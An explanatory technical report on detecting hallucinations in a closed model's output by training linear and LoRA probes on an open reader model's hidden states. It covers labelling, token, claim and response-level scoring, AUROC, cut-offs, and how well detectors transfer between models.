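# Detecting hallucinations in a closed model's text from the hidden states of an open model that reads it

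## Why a second model is needed to look inside a closed model's text

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model made up. One of the more accurate kinds of detector uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. The companies behind closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude don't release those numbers, so researchers have tried passing the finished text through a second, open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and looking for signs of fabrication in its activations. The model that produced the text is the *writer*, and the second model is the *reader*, which some papers call a surrogate, an observer or a proxy.

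The digital-rights group noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority about an everyday case of the problem. According to its announcement, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of answering that it didn't have the date. Fortune (2024) identified him as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. OpenAI told him that it couldn't correct the date. It could block the date only by blocking all answers about him.

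A user who asks a closed model for a biography of a minor politician may get a few fluent paragraphs with a birth date in the first line. An invented date looks exactly like a real one, and the user has only the text to judge by. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect errors in birthdays in particular. No pattern in language predicts someone's birthday, so a model that never learned it can only guess, with one chance in 365, and most tests of models give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

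The user can look up the date, but checking a whole page this way takes much more work. According to *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), automated fact-checking may split a single sentence into tens of claims and run several searches for each. This is why there is interest in a check that needs only one run of a model over the text.

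### Tokens, layers, hidden states and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The year 2002, for example, may become "20" followed by "02". Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers rewrites in turn. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens (the attention step) and then transforms each token's list separately. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is its list after that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

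*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used Qwen2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, as a reader. The model has 36 layers, and each produces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers for every token in the text, which comes to about 74,000 numbers per token. Nobody can tell by looking at them which ones bear on whether a date is invented.

A *probe* does that job. It is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a hidden state $h$ from one layer and returns a probability:

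$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers take texts in which they already know which parts are invented, run the model over them, collect the hidden states, and fit $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high on the invented parts and low elsewhere. For a model like Qwen2.5 3B, that means fitting only about two thousand numbers. The probe is deliberately small because, as Rathmayr and colleagues argue, a bigger classifier could work out the answer itself, and its success would no longer show that the hidden states already contained the answer.

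Obeso and colleagues also train a stronger variant, the *LoRA probe*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts a model by adding small trainable matrices to its layers. Training these matrices together with the probe changes the model's hidden states so that invented content is easier to detect.

### What closed services withhold

Getting a model's hidden states requires either its weights (its learned parameters) or a provider that returns the activations along with the answer, and closed services offer neither. According to a table in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a detector can use the hidden states, attention patterns and raw output scores of an open-weight model, but with a closed model it is "limited to final text outputs".

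Providers often withhold even the token probabilities, which would at least show how much probability the model assigned to the date it printed. Anthropic's documentation page for calling Claude models through OpenAI's software kit, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists requests for token probabilities as "ignored" and the matching response field as "always empty". On OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message according to which reasoning models don't support the feature, but *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports getting the probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

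A probe can't read the hidden states of a closed model. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) adds two situations in which a separate reader makes sense even if the model that wrote the text is open. A service may send its requests to many different models, each of which would need its own detector. Or the writing model may be so large that running it again to check its answers would double the computing bill.

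### Processing a text that another model wrote

An open model can act as the reader because a language model computes hidden states for any text it receives, whoever wrote it. To generate text, a model computes the hidden states for the text so far, picks a next token, appends it, and repeats. The test suite *OpenHalDet* (2026) collects hidden states during this process, saving them by token position and layer. Reading a finished response doesn't require repeated steps, because the model has no tokens to choose. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes joining the prompt and the response, running them through the model in a single forward pass, and keeping the hidden state at every token of the response.

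If the same model writes a text and then reads it with the same input, its hidden states match, and a probe can use either set. This is because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a token's hidden state depends on those tokens and not on whether the model generated them or received them from outside.

Even someone with a copy of a closed model's weights would have trouble recreating the hidden states behind a particular answer, because the model has to run in the same way on the same input. Rathmayr and colleagues once accidentally fitted probes at one numerical precision and ran them at another, and the hidden states changed enough to lower detection accuracy noticeably. The input includes any instructions the service adds without showing them and any reasoning the model produces before its answer. Outsiders don't have these (Anthropic mentions only a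 summarized form of Claude's reasoning).

The reading model receives only the text, not the hidden states of the model that wrote it. Suppose the writing model assigned about equal probability to three birth dates and then printed one. Its hidden states just before the date would have reflected that near-tie, but the reading model receives only the printed date. The reading model's hidden states at that point depend on its own training and the text. A probe on them can detect that a date is odd, unfamiliar, or in the kind of sentence where fabrications tend to occur, but it can't directly observe the writing model's uncertainty.

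A detector built on a reader has to be trained on that reader's own hidden states, because a probe trained on the writer's couldn't simply be carried over. Hidden states differ in length between models, ranging from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers per token among the readers in *Grounding Probes*. They also differ in meaning, and *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and Pang, 2026) reports "severe semantic inconsistency" between the hidden states of different models. The tokens don't line up either, so *HalluWord* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, matches words between two models by their character positions.

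In this report, *same-model detection* means that the reader and the writer are the same model, and *cross-model detection* means that they differ. Deng and colleagues instead use "cross-model" for a detector trained on the hidden states of some models and then applied to the hidden states of a new one. *HalluWord* includes one method of that sort and one that uses a separate reader. A detector that needs the writer's hidden states, even if it then translates them, can't be used when the writer is closed.

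### What counts as a hallucination, and how large a piece gets the label

"Hallucination" can mean two different faults. A *factual hallucination* is a false or invented statement about the world. *Ungrounded content* is a statement that a supplied source document doesn't support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) makes the same distinction, using the terms factuality and faithfulness. An answer can have either fault without the other. If a user supplies a document with the wrong birth year and the model repeats it, the answer is grounded but false. If the model instead gives the right year from its training, the answer is true but ungrounded.

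To detect ungrounded content, the open model has to compare the text with a source it is also given, but to detect a factual hallucination without a source, it can use only what it learned in training and any cues in the wording. Rathmayr and colleagues study detection with a source, and Obeso and colleagues study it without one. A good result in one setting may not carry over to the other.

Detectors also differ in how much text gets a single label. The coarsest choice is the whole response. Rathmayr and colleagues mark a response as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support, which suits a service that must decide whether to send the answer. This rule is much less informative for a biography, which can mix correct and false details. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labelled 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with about 120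 small units of meaning in each, and counted 15% of those units as hallucinated. One sentence, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia," gives the right date but the wrong town. Fortune (2025) reported a more serious case, in which ChatGPT got a man's home town right but accused him of an attempted murder that never happened.

Some systems check *claims*, short statements taken from the text, such as "He was born in Ramos Mejia." This can catch an error that wrongly links two real things, such as a person and a prize that somebody else won. But the rewritten claim no longer corresponds to particular tokens, and probes work on tokens. Obeso and colleagues therefore label *spans*, continuous stretches of text such as a name, a date or a citation, and give each span the highest score among its tokens. They use the maximum because an error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps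 only the "02" is wrong, and averaging would dilute its score.

Token labels are finer still. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) label each token as the beginning of a hallucinated span, the continuation of one, or neither. Beginnings make up between 0.5% and 2.4% of all tokens in their three test sets. Raw accuracy is therefore a poor way to score these systems, because a detector that never flagged a beginning would be useless but still right about nearly every token.

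### Scoring a detector with AUROC

Most of the papers instead report AUROC (some write AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one.

Take a biography with five items to check. The prize and the birthplace are invented; the university, the birth date and the first employer are real. A probe gives these scores:

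| Item | Truth | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | invented | 0.9 |
| University | real | 0.6 |
| Birthplace | invented | 0.4 |
| Birth date | real | 0.3 |
| First employer | real | 0.1 |

Two invented items and three real ones make six pairs. The prize scores higher than all three real items. The birthplace scores higher than the birth date and the employer but lower than the university. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

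AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare detectors whose scores run on different scales. But it doesn't provide the cut-off a user needs to decide what to flag. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe in the table would correctly flag the prize, wrongly flag the university and miss the birthplace.

For real figures, take the same-model case. When Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, check its own long answers, a linear probe reached 0.87 and a LoRA probe 0.90. Semantic entropy, a rival method that samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, reached 0.71. An AUROC of 0.90 sounds better than it feels in use. At a cut-off that wrongly flags one sound item in ten, that LoRA probe finds 72% of the hallucinated ones. On a biography like those of Yeh and colleagues, with 18 invented items among 120, the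 same rates would mean about 13 inventions caught, 5 missed and 10 sound items flagged by mistake. (This mixes two datasets, so it's only a rough picture.)

An AUROC also depends on the items used to compute it. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe scores 0.894 when they pool the answers of six writers and 0.857 when they score each writer separately and average the results. Some writers hallucinate far more often than others, so distinguishing between writers raises a probe's pooled score.

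### Two questions about the reader

The frontier model that writes the text has very likely learned far more facts than an open-weight reader small enough to run cheaply on every answer. The writer may know an obscure politician's birth date and state it correctly, but the reader may be unable to distinguish it from any other unfamiliar date. This raises the questions of how much accuracy a detector loses when its reader lacks the writer's knowledge, and whether a larger reader that has learned more facts would recover it.

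The answers depend on why cross-model detection works. One possibility is that models share signs of fabrication, so a reader's hidden states can reveal a fabricated claim even if the reader never learned the fact. Another is that a reader can check only facts it has learned, so detection fails on facts that only the writer has learned. Obeso and colleagues express both views. They write that their probes capture mostly "model-agnostic features of factuality", but also suggest that small detector models "simply lack the knowledge to verify" some of what larger models get right.

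## How a reader-based detector is built and run

To build a reader-based detector, researchers collect texts from one or more writers, label the errors and align the labels with the reader's tokens. They then run the reader over the texts, take the hidden states from one layer, fit a probe to them and choose a cut-off.

### Collecting and labelling the texts

A probe can learn to detect errors only from texts that contain some, so the prompts have to elicit them. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and added about ten times as many on specialist topics, notable people, research citations and court cases. They asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible in each answer. They used only famous court cases because models often refused to answer about obscure ones, and a refusal contains almost nothing to label.

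They then gave each answer to Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search. The model picked out names, dates, places and citations, copied each one word for word, and marked each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. They counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure fact that the search can't find is labeled as a hallucination in the training data.

These labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors but flagged 16% of the correct items it examined. These false flags matter most for writers that rarely make things up. If 10 of every 100 items were invented, Claude would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 90.

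Labelling by search also costs money. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two-thirds of it for search queries. Rathmayr and colleagues avoided this cost by using RAGTruth, a public collection of responses in which people had already marked the passages that a source document didn't support.

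### Lining the labels up with the reader's tokens

Suppose a writer produces the sentence "She was born in Graz in 2002" about Anna Reiter, an imaginary politician born in Graz in 2004. Claude marks "Graz" as supported and "2002" as not supported. A program then searches the sentence for those exact strings, finds them at characters 17 to 20 and 25 to 28, and would discard the label for any string it couldn't find. This catches hallucinations by the labelling model, which once corrected the text on a $5 million investment in Facebook that the text had never mentioned.

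The program then looks up which characters each of the reader's tokens covers and gives every token inside a labeled span that span's label. One model may split "2002" into "200" and "2", and another into "20" and "02", but the year occupies characters 25 to 28 either way. Researchers can therefore label a text once and use the labels with any reader.

Next, the reader processes the question and the response in a single forward pass. Rathmayr and colleagues supply the source passages, the question, the word "Response:" and then the response, and cut off anything beyond 4,096 tokens. The response comes last, so an input that was too long would lose the end of the very text under examination. (None of their test inputs was that long.)

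Researchers also have to choose which layer to read, and their choices differ. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Obeso and colleagues attach their probe at layer 30, 95% of the way up. Han and colleagues got their best results for the same model at layers 13 and 14, and Rathmayr and colleagues chose a layer near the midpoint. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) found the best layers between 13 and 18 for Llama but between 19 and 25 for a Qwen model with 28 layers. Rathmayr and colleagues found that reading the final layer instead of the best one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. Researchers usually try several layers on part of the training data and keep the best.

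### Scoring each token

The design of Obeso and colleagues gives every token its own score. They mostly tested models on their own text, but the design works unchanged with a separate reader. For token $i$, with hidden state $h_i$ at the chosen layer, the probe formula becomes

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

and the rule that a span $s$ takes its highest token score becomes

$$p_s = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

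Here is the sentence about Anna Reiter with made-up scores. A label of 1 means that the token belongs to a hallucinated span.

| Token | She | was | born | in | Gra | z | in | 20 | 02 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

"Graz" scores 0.15 and "2002" scores 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.6, the detector flags the year and leaves the town alone.

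The reader's hidden state at "20" can't depend on later tokens, so it would be exactly the same in the correct sentence, "She was born in Graz in 2004". Any probe would therefore give "20" the same score in both sentences. The low score isn't a fault of the probe, because matching the labels would require a high score in the incorrect sentence, where the whole year is marked as wrong, and a low score in the correct one.

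Obeso and colleagues deal with this in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. It mixes a term for tokens with a term for spans:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i)$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of token $i$ and span $s$. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the penalty for a score $p$. It equals $-\ln p$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when the label is 0, so it is small for a score near the label and very large for a confident mistake. The weight $c_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 for all others.

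In the example, the token term is about 20.7, and "20" contributes 16.1 of that. Training on this term would mostly push the probe to raise its score on two correct digits. The span term is only 0.3, because the high score on "02" is enough to classify the year correctly. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe learns first from the many token labels and then increasingly from the spans, so it can put the high score on whichever token reveals the error.

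The weight of 10 keeps the many ordinary words from dominating the loss. It also reduces the effect of errors that the labelling missed. The tokens in those errors count as background, so the penalty for scoring them high is only a tenth of what it would be inside a labelled span.

The spans in a new text are not marked, so the system has to highlight single tokens or use another tool to find the names and dates. The published AUROC figures apply only when the spans are already known.

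### Scoring each claim

Han and colleagues first have a helper model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, split the text into claims. From the example, it might produce "Anna Reiter was born in Graz" and "Anna Reiter was born in 2002". The helper has to replace "She" with the name because the reader will process each claim alone. It also records which part of the text each claim came from.

The reader runs over one claim at a time, and the probe uses only the hidden state $h_c$ of the claim's last token:

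$$p_c = \sigma(w \cdot h_c + b)$$

In this design, $p_c$ is the probability that the claim is true, so a low score indicates a possible hallucination. The last token is the natural choice because only its hidden state can depend on the entire claim. When Han and colleagues used the first token instead, AUROC on their validation data for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.55.

To fit the probe, they minimise the average penalty over the set of training claims $C$ plus a charge for large weights:

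$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathrm{BCE}(y_c, p_c) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. It drives most weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the hidden state. This guards against memorising the training claims, which numbered between about 1,500 and 4,500 for each of their models.

The system then colours the original text by score. Both claims in the example use the words "She was born in", and the system assigns shared words to whichever claim came first. "She was born in Graz" therefore gets the first claim's score, and "in 2002" gets the second's.

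Without the surrounding text, the probe can't use the fact that one false claim often makes nearby claims less likely to be true. The design also depends on the helper model to split the text faithfully. The helper's rewriting removes much of the writer's own phrasing, so a probe that still works on the rewritten claims probably relies less on style than a token-level probe might.

### Scoring the whole response

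Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states of all the tokens in the response, a set written here as $R$:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} h_i$$

They leave the tokens of the source passages and the question out of the average, since a faithful and an unfaithful response to the same question would share them. (The source still affects the result, because the response tokens' hidden states depend on it through attention.) They then rescale each number in $\bar h$ to a common range, compress the result to 512 numbers and fit a linear probe:

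$$p = \sigma\left(w \cdot W^{\top}\frac{\bar h - \mu}{s} + b\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each number over the training texts. The compression $W$ comes from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most from text to text.

The compression is meant to prevent overfitting. The largest reader, Qwen2.5 14B, has hidden states of 5,120 numbers, and there were only 15,090 training responses. Without compression, a probe on this reader at the default settings ranked the training responses almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on new ones, compared with 0.89 with compression. Stronger penalties on large weights worked about as well as compression. A more complicated classifier seems unlikely to help much, because Aiersilan found that small neural networks rarely beat linear probes by more than 0.01 in AUROC.

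Averaging can also bury a small error. In a 500-token biography, the two tokens of a wrong year make up 0.4% of the average.

Singh and colleagues also score whole answers, but they fit their classifiers to summary measurements instead of the hidden states. They compute between 491 and 2,135 numbers per answer, depending on the reader model, including the size of the hidden states at each layer and how much attention each part of the model gives to the source document. Four classifiers use these numbers, and a fifth combines their outputs. Attention to the source accounts for about half of what one of the four relies on, so the method would lose much of the information it uses if there were no source document.

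### Choosing a cut-off

A cut-off that works for one writer can fail for another because writers differ in how often they hallucinate. In the RAGTruth test set, 35% of all responses contain unsupported content, but only 9% of GPT-4's do. At the 35% rate, a detector that catches 70% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones would raise 245 correct alarms and 65 false ones per 1,000 responses. At the 9% rate, the same detector would raise 63 correct alarms and 91 false ones.

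Rathmayr and colleagues therefore tell users whose text has a different hallucination rate to set their own threshold. Setting it properly requires some labelled text from the writer model, even if the probe itself needs none.

In a test on short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B and substituted "I don't know" whenever any token scored above 0.5. The share of questions the model attempted fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 28% to 50%. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell from about 21 to 10. A service with a separate reader could get the same effect by withholding finished answers, but it would also lose right answers.

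### What a separate reader changes

A model that checks its own text has already computed the hidden states while writing, so running the probe adds almost no computation. A separate reader needs its own forward pass. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Rathmayr and colleagues measured an average of 60 milliseconds per response for a reader with 3 billion parameters and 198 milliseconds for one with 14 billion. The probe itself took less than half a millisecond.

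The claim-level design requires more computation because it takes one pass per claim and the helper model must write out the claims. But Han and colleagues estimate that it needs about a hundredth of the computation of a method that samples ten answers from Llama 3.1 405B and compares them.

A separate reader may also lack part of the writer's input. For example, if a service's hidden instructions tell the writer to play a fictional doctor, the reader receives only a biography of someone who doesn't exist, and the probe may well flag every line. If the writer quotes a document the reader never receives, a correct figure from that document may look just as unfamiliar as an invented one. Builders can reduce the problem by giving the reader whatever input they control, such as the user's question and any retrieved documents, and by training the probe on inputs in the same format.

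Builders of a reader-based detector can change the reader as much as they like, because its only job is to supply hidden states to a probe and damage to its own output doesn't matter. The LoRA probe that Obeso and colleagues attached to Llama 3.1 8B raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89, but it also altered the model's writing. Without a limit on these changes, the altered model won only 36% of comparisons against the original, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71% to 63%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities removed the damage.

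Not having to preserve the quality of the writing doesn't seem to improve accuracy much, though. The penalty that kept the writing intact lowered AUROC by only 0.004. With a separate reader, the main benefit is that its builders don't have to balance detection against writing quality or retest the writer after every change to the detector.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers in this field use "transfer" for three different operations.

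One way to run a reader-based detector is to keep the reader and its probe fixed and apply them to text from a new writer model. Checking a closed model's output requires this to work, and it did in tests by Obeso and colleagues, with only a small loss of accuracy.

Researchers can also train a reader's probe on labelled text that a different model wrote. This saves money because they can reuse an expensive set of labels. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for their two main Llama models on text from all five models in their study.

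The remaining operation is to apply probe weights fitted to one model's hidden states to those of another model. Deng and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with three models of about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. Their hidden states have equal length, so a probe from one model fits the others without conversion. The researchers drew up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. For each model, they trained three existing detectors on a fifth of the examples and tested them on the rest.

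All three detectors did well on the model they came from. On either of the other models, they fell to nearly random accuracy.

The probe's weights work on text from new writers but fail when moved to another reader, because only changing the reader changes what the numbers in the hidden states mean. When a fixed reader processes a new writer's text, the numbers keep their meaning, so the weights still apply to the right ones. Each model develops its own arrangement of these numbers during training, so the 500th number in Llama's hidden state has no particular connection to the 500th in Qwen's.

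A probe trained on one model can fail completely on another, as a toy example shows. Suppose model A's hidden state is (1, 0) for invented text and (0, 0) for sound text. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0, separating the two perfectly. Suppose model B encodes the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so that invented text gives (0, 1) and sound text still gives (0, 0). The old probe scores both at 0, which is no better than guessing, while a new probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly.

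More generally, if B's hidden states are A's after a rotation $Q$, then rotating the probe's weights as well gives the old scores, since $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$. The unrotated weights give $w \cdot (Qh)$, which can be unrelated to the old scores. Two models can therefore contain the same signs of fabrication even if no probe trained on one works unchanged on the other. Real models probably differ by more than a rotation, but the pilot result isn't evidence against shared signs.

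Another experiment by Deng and colleagues supports this interpretation. They kept the model fixed and changed the subject matter, training on six benchmarks and testing on the seventh. Existing detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68, compared with about 0.50 to 0.52 on unfamiliar model families. The researchers caution that the training data also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't prove that mismatched hidden states caused the failure.

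Some methods try to make a detector work across different models. Deng and colleagues' method, CHORD, uses relations among hidden states, such as the distances between tokens and between layers, and averages 0.80 on models from families absent from its training. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) describes how to compress hidden states of any size to a common format, so that different models can share a detector. Neither method works on a closed writer, since both need the tested model's hidden states.

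They could help someone replace the reader, but refitting is already quick. Rathmayr and colleagues needed less than an hour on one A100 to compute a new reader's hidden states and fit its probe, plus a one-time search for the best layer if the reader came from an unfamiliar family. Producing the labels takes the most work, but they can be reused with any reader.

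## The view that models share signs of fabrication

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* that the quality of an answer depends only on the question and the answer. A wrong birth date, for example, is wrong whichever model wrote it. They reason that the hidden states of any open model that processes both the question and the answer may be useful for judging the answer, and they build a detector for closed models on this basis.

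If models share signs of fabrication, it should matter little which model wrote the text. Models may share these signs for two reasons, and both may hold. They may go wrong on the same things, so that a fact the writer never learned well is usually one the reader never learned well either. Or they may represent true and false statements in similar ways, so that a fabrication leaves a similar trace in any reader's hidden states. The evidence that models go wrong on the same things is older and, so far, stronger.

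### Borrowing confidence from a weaker model

In late 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 returned token probabilities, so Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, looked for another way to estimate how likely the models' answers were to be right. They first asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 1. GPT-4's replies were too coarse to rank its answers well. Across twelve sets of multiple-choice questions, it used only eight different values and gave 0.9 half the time.

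They then put the same questions to Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model from Meta, without showing it what GPT-4 had written. For each question, they kept GPT-4's answer but took as its confidence the probability that Llama 2 had assigned to its own answer. If Llama 2 chose B with a probability of 0.9 and GPT-4 chose C, the method gave GPT-4's C a confidence of 0.9.

Oddly enough, this worked slightly better than asking GPT-4. How much better depends on the metric. The main one in the paper goes by the name AUC but isn't AUROC. Suppose a service answers only the share $c$ of questions with the highest confidence, and let $A(c)$ be its accuracy on those. The AUC is the average of $A(c)$ over all values of $c$:

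$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

If a model gets three of four questions right and its wrong answer has the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the one, two, three and four highest-confidence answers is 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, which average to an AUC of 0.94. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the accuracies are 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, which average to 0.48. Random confidence scores give an AUC of 0.75 on average, the same as the model's ordinary accuracy. An accurate model therefore gets a high AUC even if its confidence scores are uninformative.

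GPT-4 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly, so random confidence scores would give an AUC of 73.5%. GPT-4's stated confidence gave an AUC of 80.5%, and Llama 2's probabilities gave 82.1%. AUROC, which corrects for the baseline set by accuracy, improved only slightly, from 0.646 with stated confidence to 0.657 with Llama 2's probabilities. The AUROC of Llama 2's probabilities was 0.738 on its own answers, 0.708 on GPT-3.5's and 0.657 on GPT-4's.

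It's still surprising that they worked at all on answers Llama 2 hadn't read. Shrivastava and colleagues explain it by overlap in what the models get right. Across questions, GPT-4's right answers had a correlation of 0.39 with those of Llama 2 70B and 0.19 with those of the smaller Llama 2 13B, where 0 would mean no relation. Combined with the models' average accuracies, these correlations imply that GPT-4 was right on about 88% of the questions that the 70B model got right, and on 53% of those it got wrong. For the 13B model the gap is narrower, 82% against 66%. (This treats the twelve sets as one pool, so the percentages are rough.)

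A model's probabilities can also indicate that a question is hard, even when the model can't answer it. The model spreads probability across the options on a hard question instead of putting nearly all of it on one, as it does on an easy question. If the same questions are hard for GPT-4, the spread also predicts GPT-4's errors.

The method did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2's probabilities scored about 0.54 there, against 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence. Perhaps a model that has learned the popular wrong answer shows little uncertainty on these questions.

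The experiment shows that a question's difficulty carries over from an open model to a closed one, but the confidence score applies to the question as a whole. If a biography contained a real birthplace and an invented prize, the score couldn't be used to identify which detail was invented. The open model has to read the text to make that distinction.

### Letting the second model read the answer

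Liu and colleagues do give the second model, their "tool LLM", the answer together with the question. They collect its hidden states and measure how much probability it assigned to each token and how evenly it spread the rest. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, then uses these to predict whether the answer is correct.

They tested three writers on trivia, questions about a supplied passage, translation, and multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 7B, a Google model, read the answers of the two Llama models, and Llama 2 7B read Gemma's. Each cell below gives two AUROCs, the first using features from the separate reader's hidden states and the second using features from the writer's own.

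| Writer | Reader | Trivia | Passage questions | Translation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.879 / 0.882 | 0.737 / 0.762 | 0.863 / 0.855 | 0.765 / 0.833 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | 0.925 / 0.897 | 0.848 / 0.807 | 0.792 / 0.779 | 0.732 / 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | 0.843 / 0.874 | 0.745 / 0.769 | 0.700 / 0.745 | 0.766 / 0.830 |

The averages are close, 0.80 for the separate readers and 0.81 for same-model detection, but the rows differ a good deal. Gemma detected Llama 2's errors better than Llama 2 did on all four tasks, and detected Llama 3's errors worse than Llama 3 did on all four. The researchers suggest that Gemma's hidden states contain better information about the answers than Llama 2's do. The choice of reader therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the reader and the writer are the same model.

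Although Liu and colleagues designed this method for closed models, all the writers they used were small open models. They also trained a separate classifier for each writer, using labelled answers from that writer. Someone checking a new closed model would first have to collect and label its answers.

### Every reader on every writer

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a detector needs labelled text from the model whose answers it scores. They trained a LoRA probe for each of five open-weight chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B), using labelled text that the same model had written. All five models answered the same test prompts, and each probe scored all five sets of answers, giving 5 same-model and 20 cross-model combinations.

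The cross-model AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model ones. The LoRA probes for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on their own models' long answers, so a loss of 0.02 to 0.04 would leave a detector between 0.83 and 0.88. Semantic entropy reached only about 0.71 or 0.72 on the two Llama models.

They also tested whether the training text mattered when the reader stayed the same. They trained the Mistral detector once on Mistral's own answers and once on Llama 3.1 8B's, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. The difference should have been larger if the detector depended on the quirks of one model's writing. They conclude from this that the probes capture mostly "model-agnostic" features.

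Two trends in the same grid fit less well with the view that models share signs of fabrication. Larger readers did better on every writer's text, and every reader did worse on text from larger writers. Neither trend would be expected if all models shared these signs to the same degree. Obeso and colleagues attribute the lower scores on larger writers' text to correct statements that a small reader hasn't learned enough to verify.

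The advantage of larger readers is hard to interpret. The researchers note that a LoRA probe with identical settings has more trainable parameters on a larger model, which may explain part of the advantage. The training sets may also have differed in size. Elsewhere in the paper, the two Llama models have 8,000 long training answers each and the other three have 2,000. If the grid used these sets, reader size and the amount of training data varied together. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using other models, that the reader's size matters more than whether it matches the writer.

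The small losses may be weaker evidence that models share signs of fabrication than they appear. The labels count true but unconfirmed facts as hallucinated, so a probe that detected only obscurity would be marked correct for flagging those facts, whichever model wrote the text.

None of the five models that wrote the text was closed. Singh and colleagues say that their reader model works as well on GPT-4's text as on text from open models, but they give it a source document to compare with the answer.

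### Why models go wrong on the same things

The shared-difficulty argument depends on models succeeding and failing on the same questions much more often than chance would produce, and they do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Two models that each got 60% right, with independent errors, would do so on only 52%.

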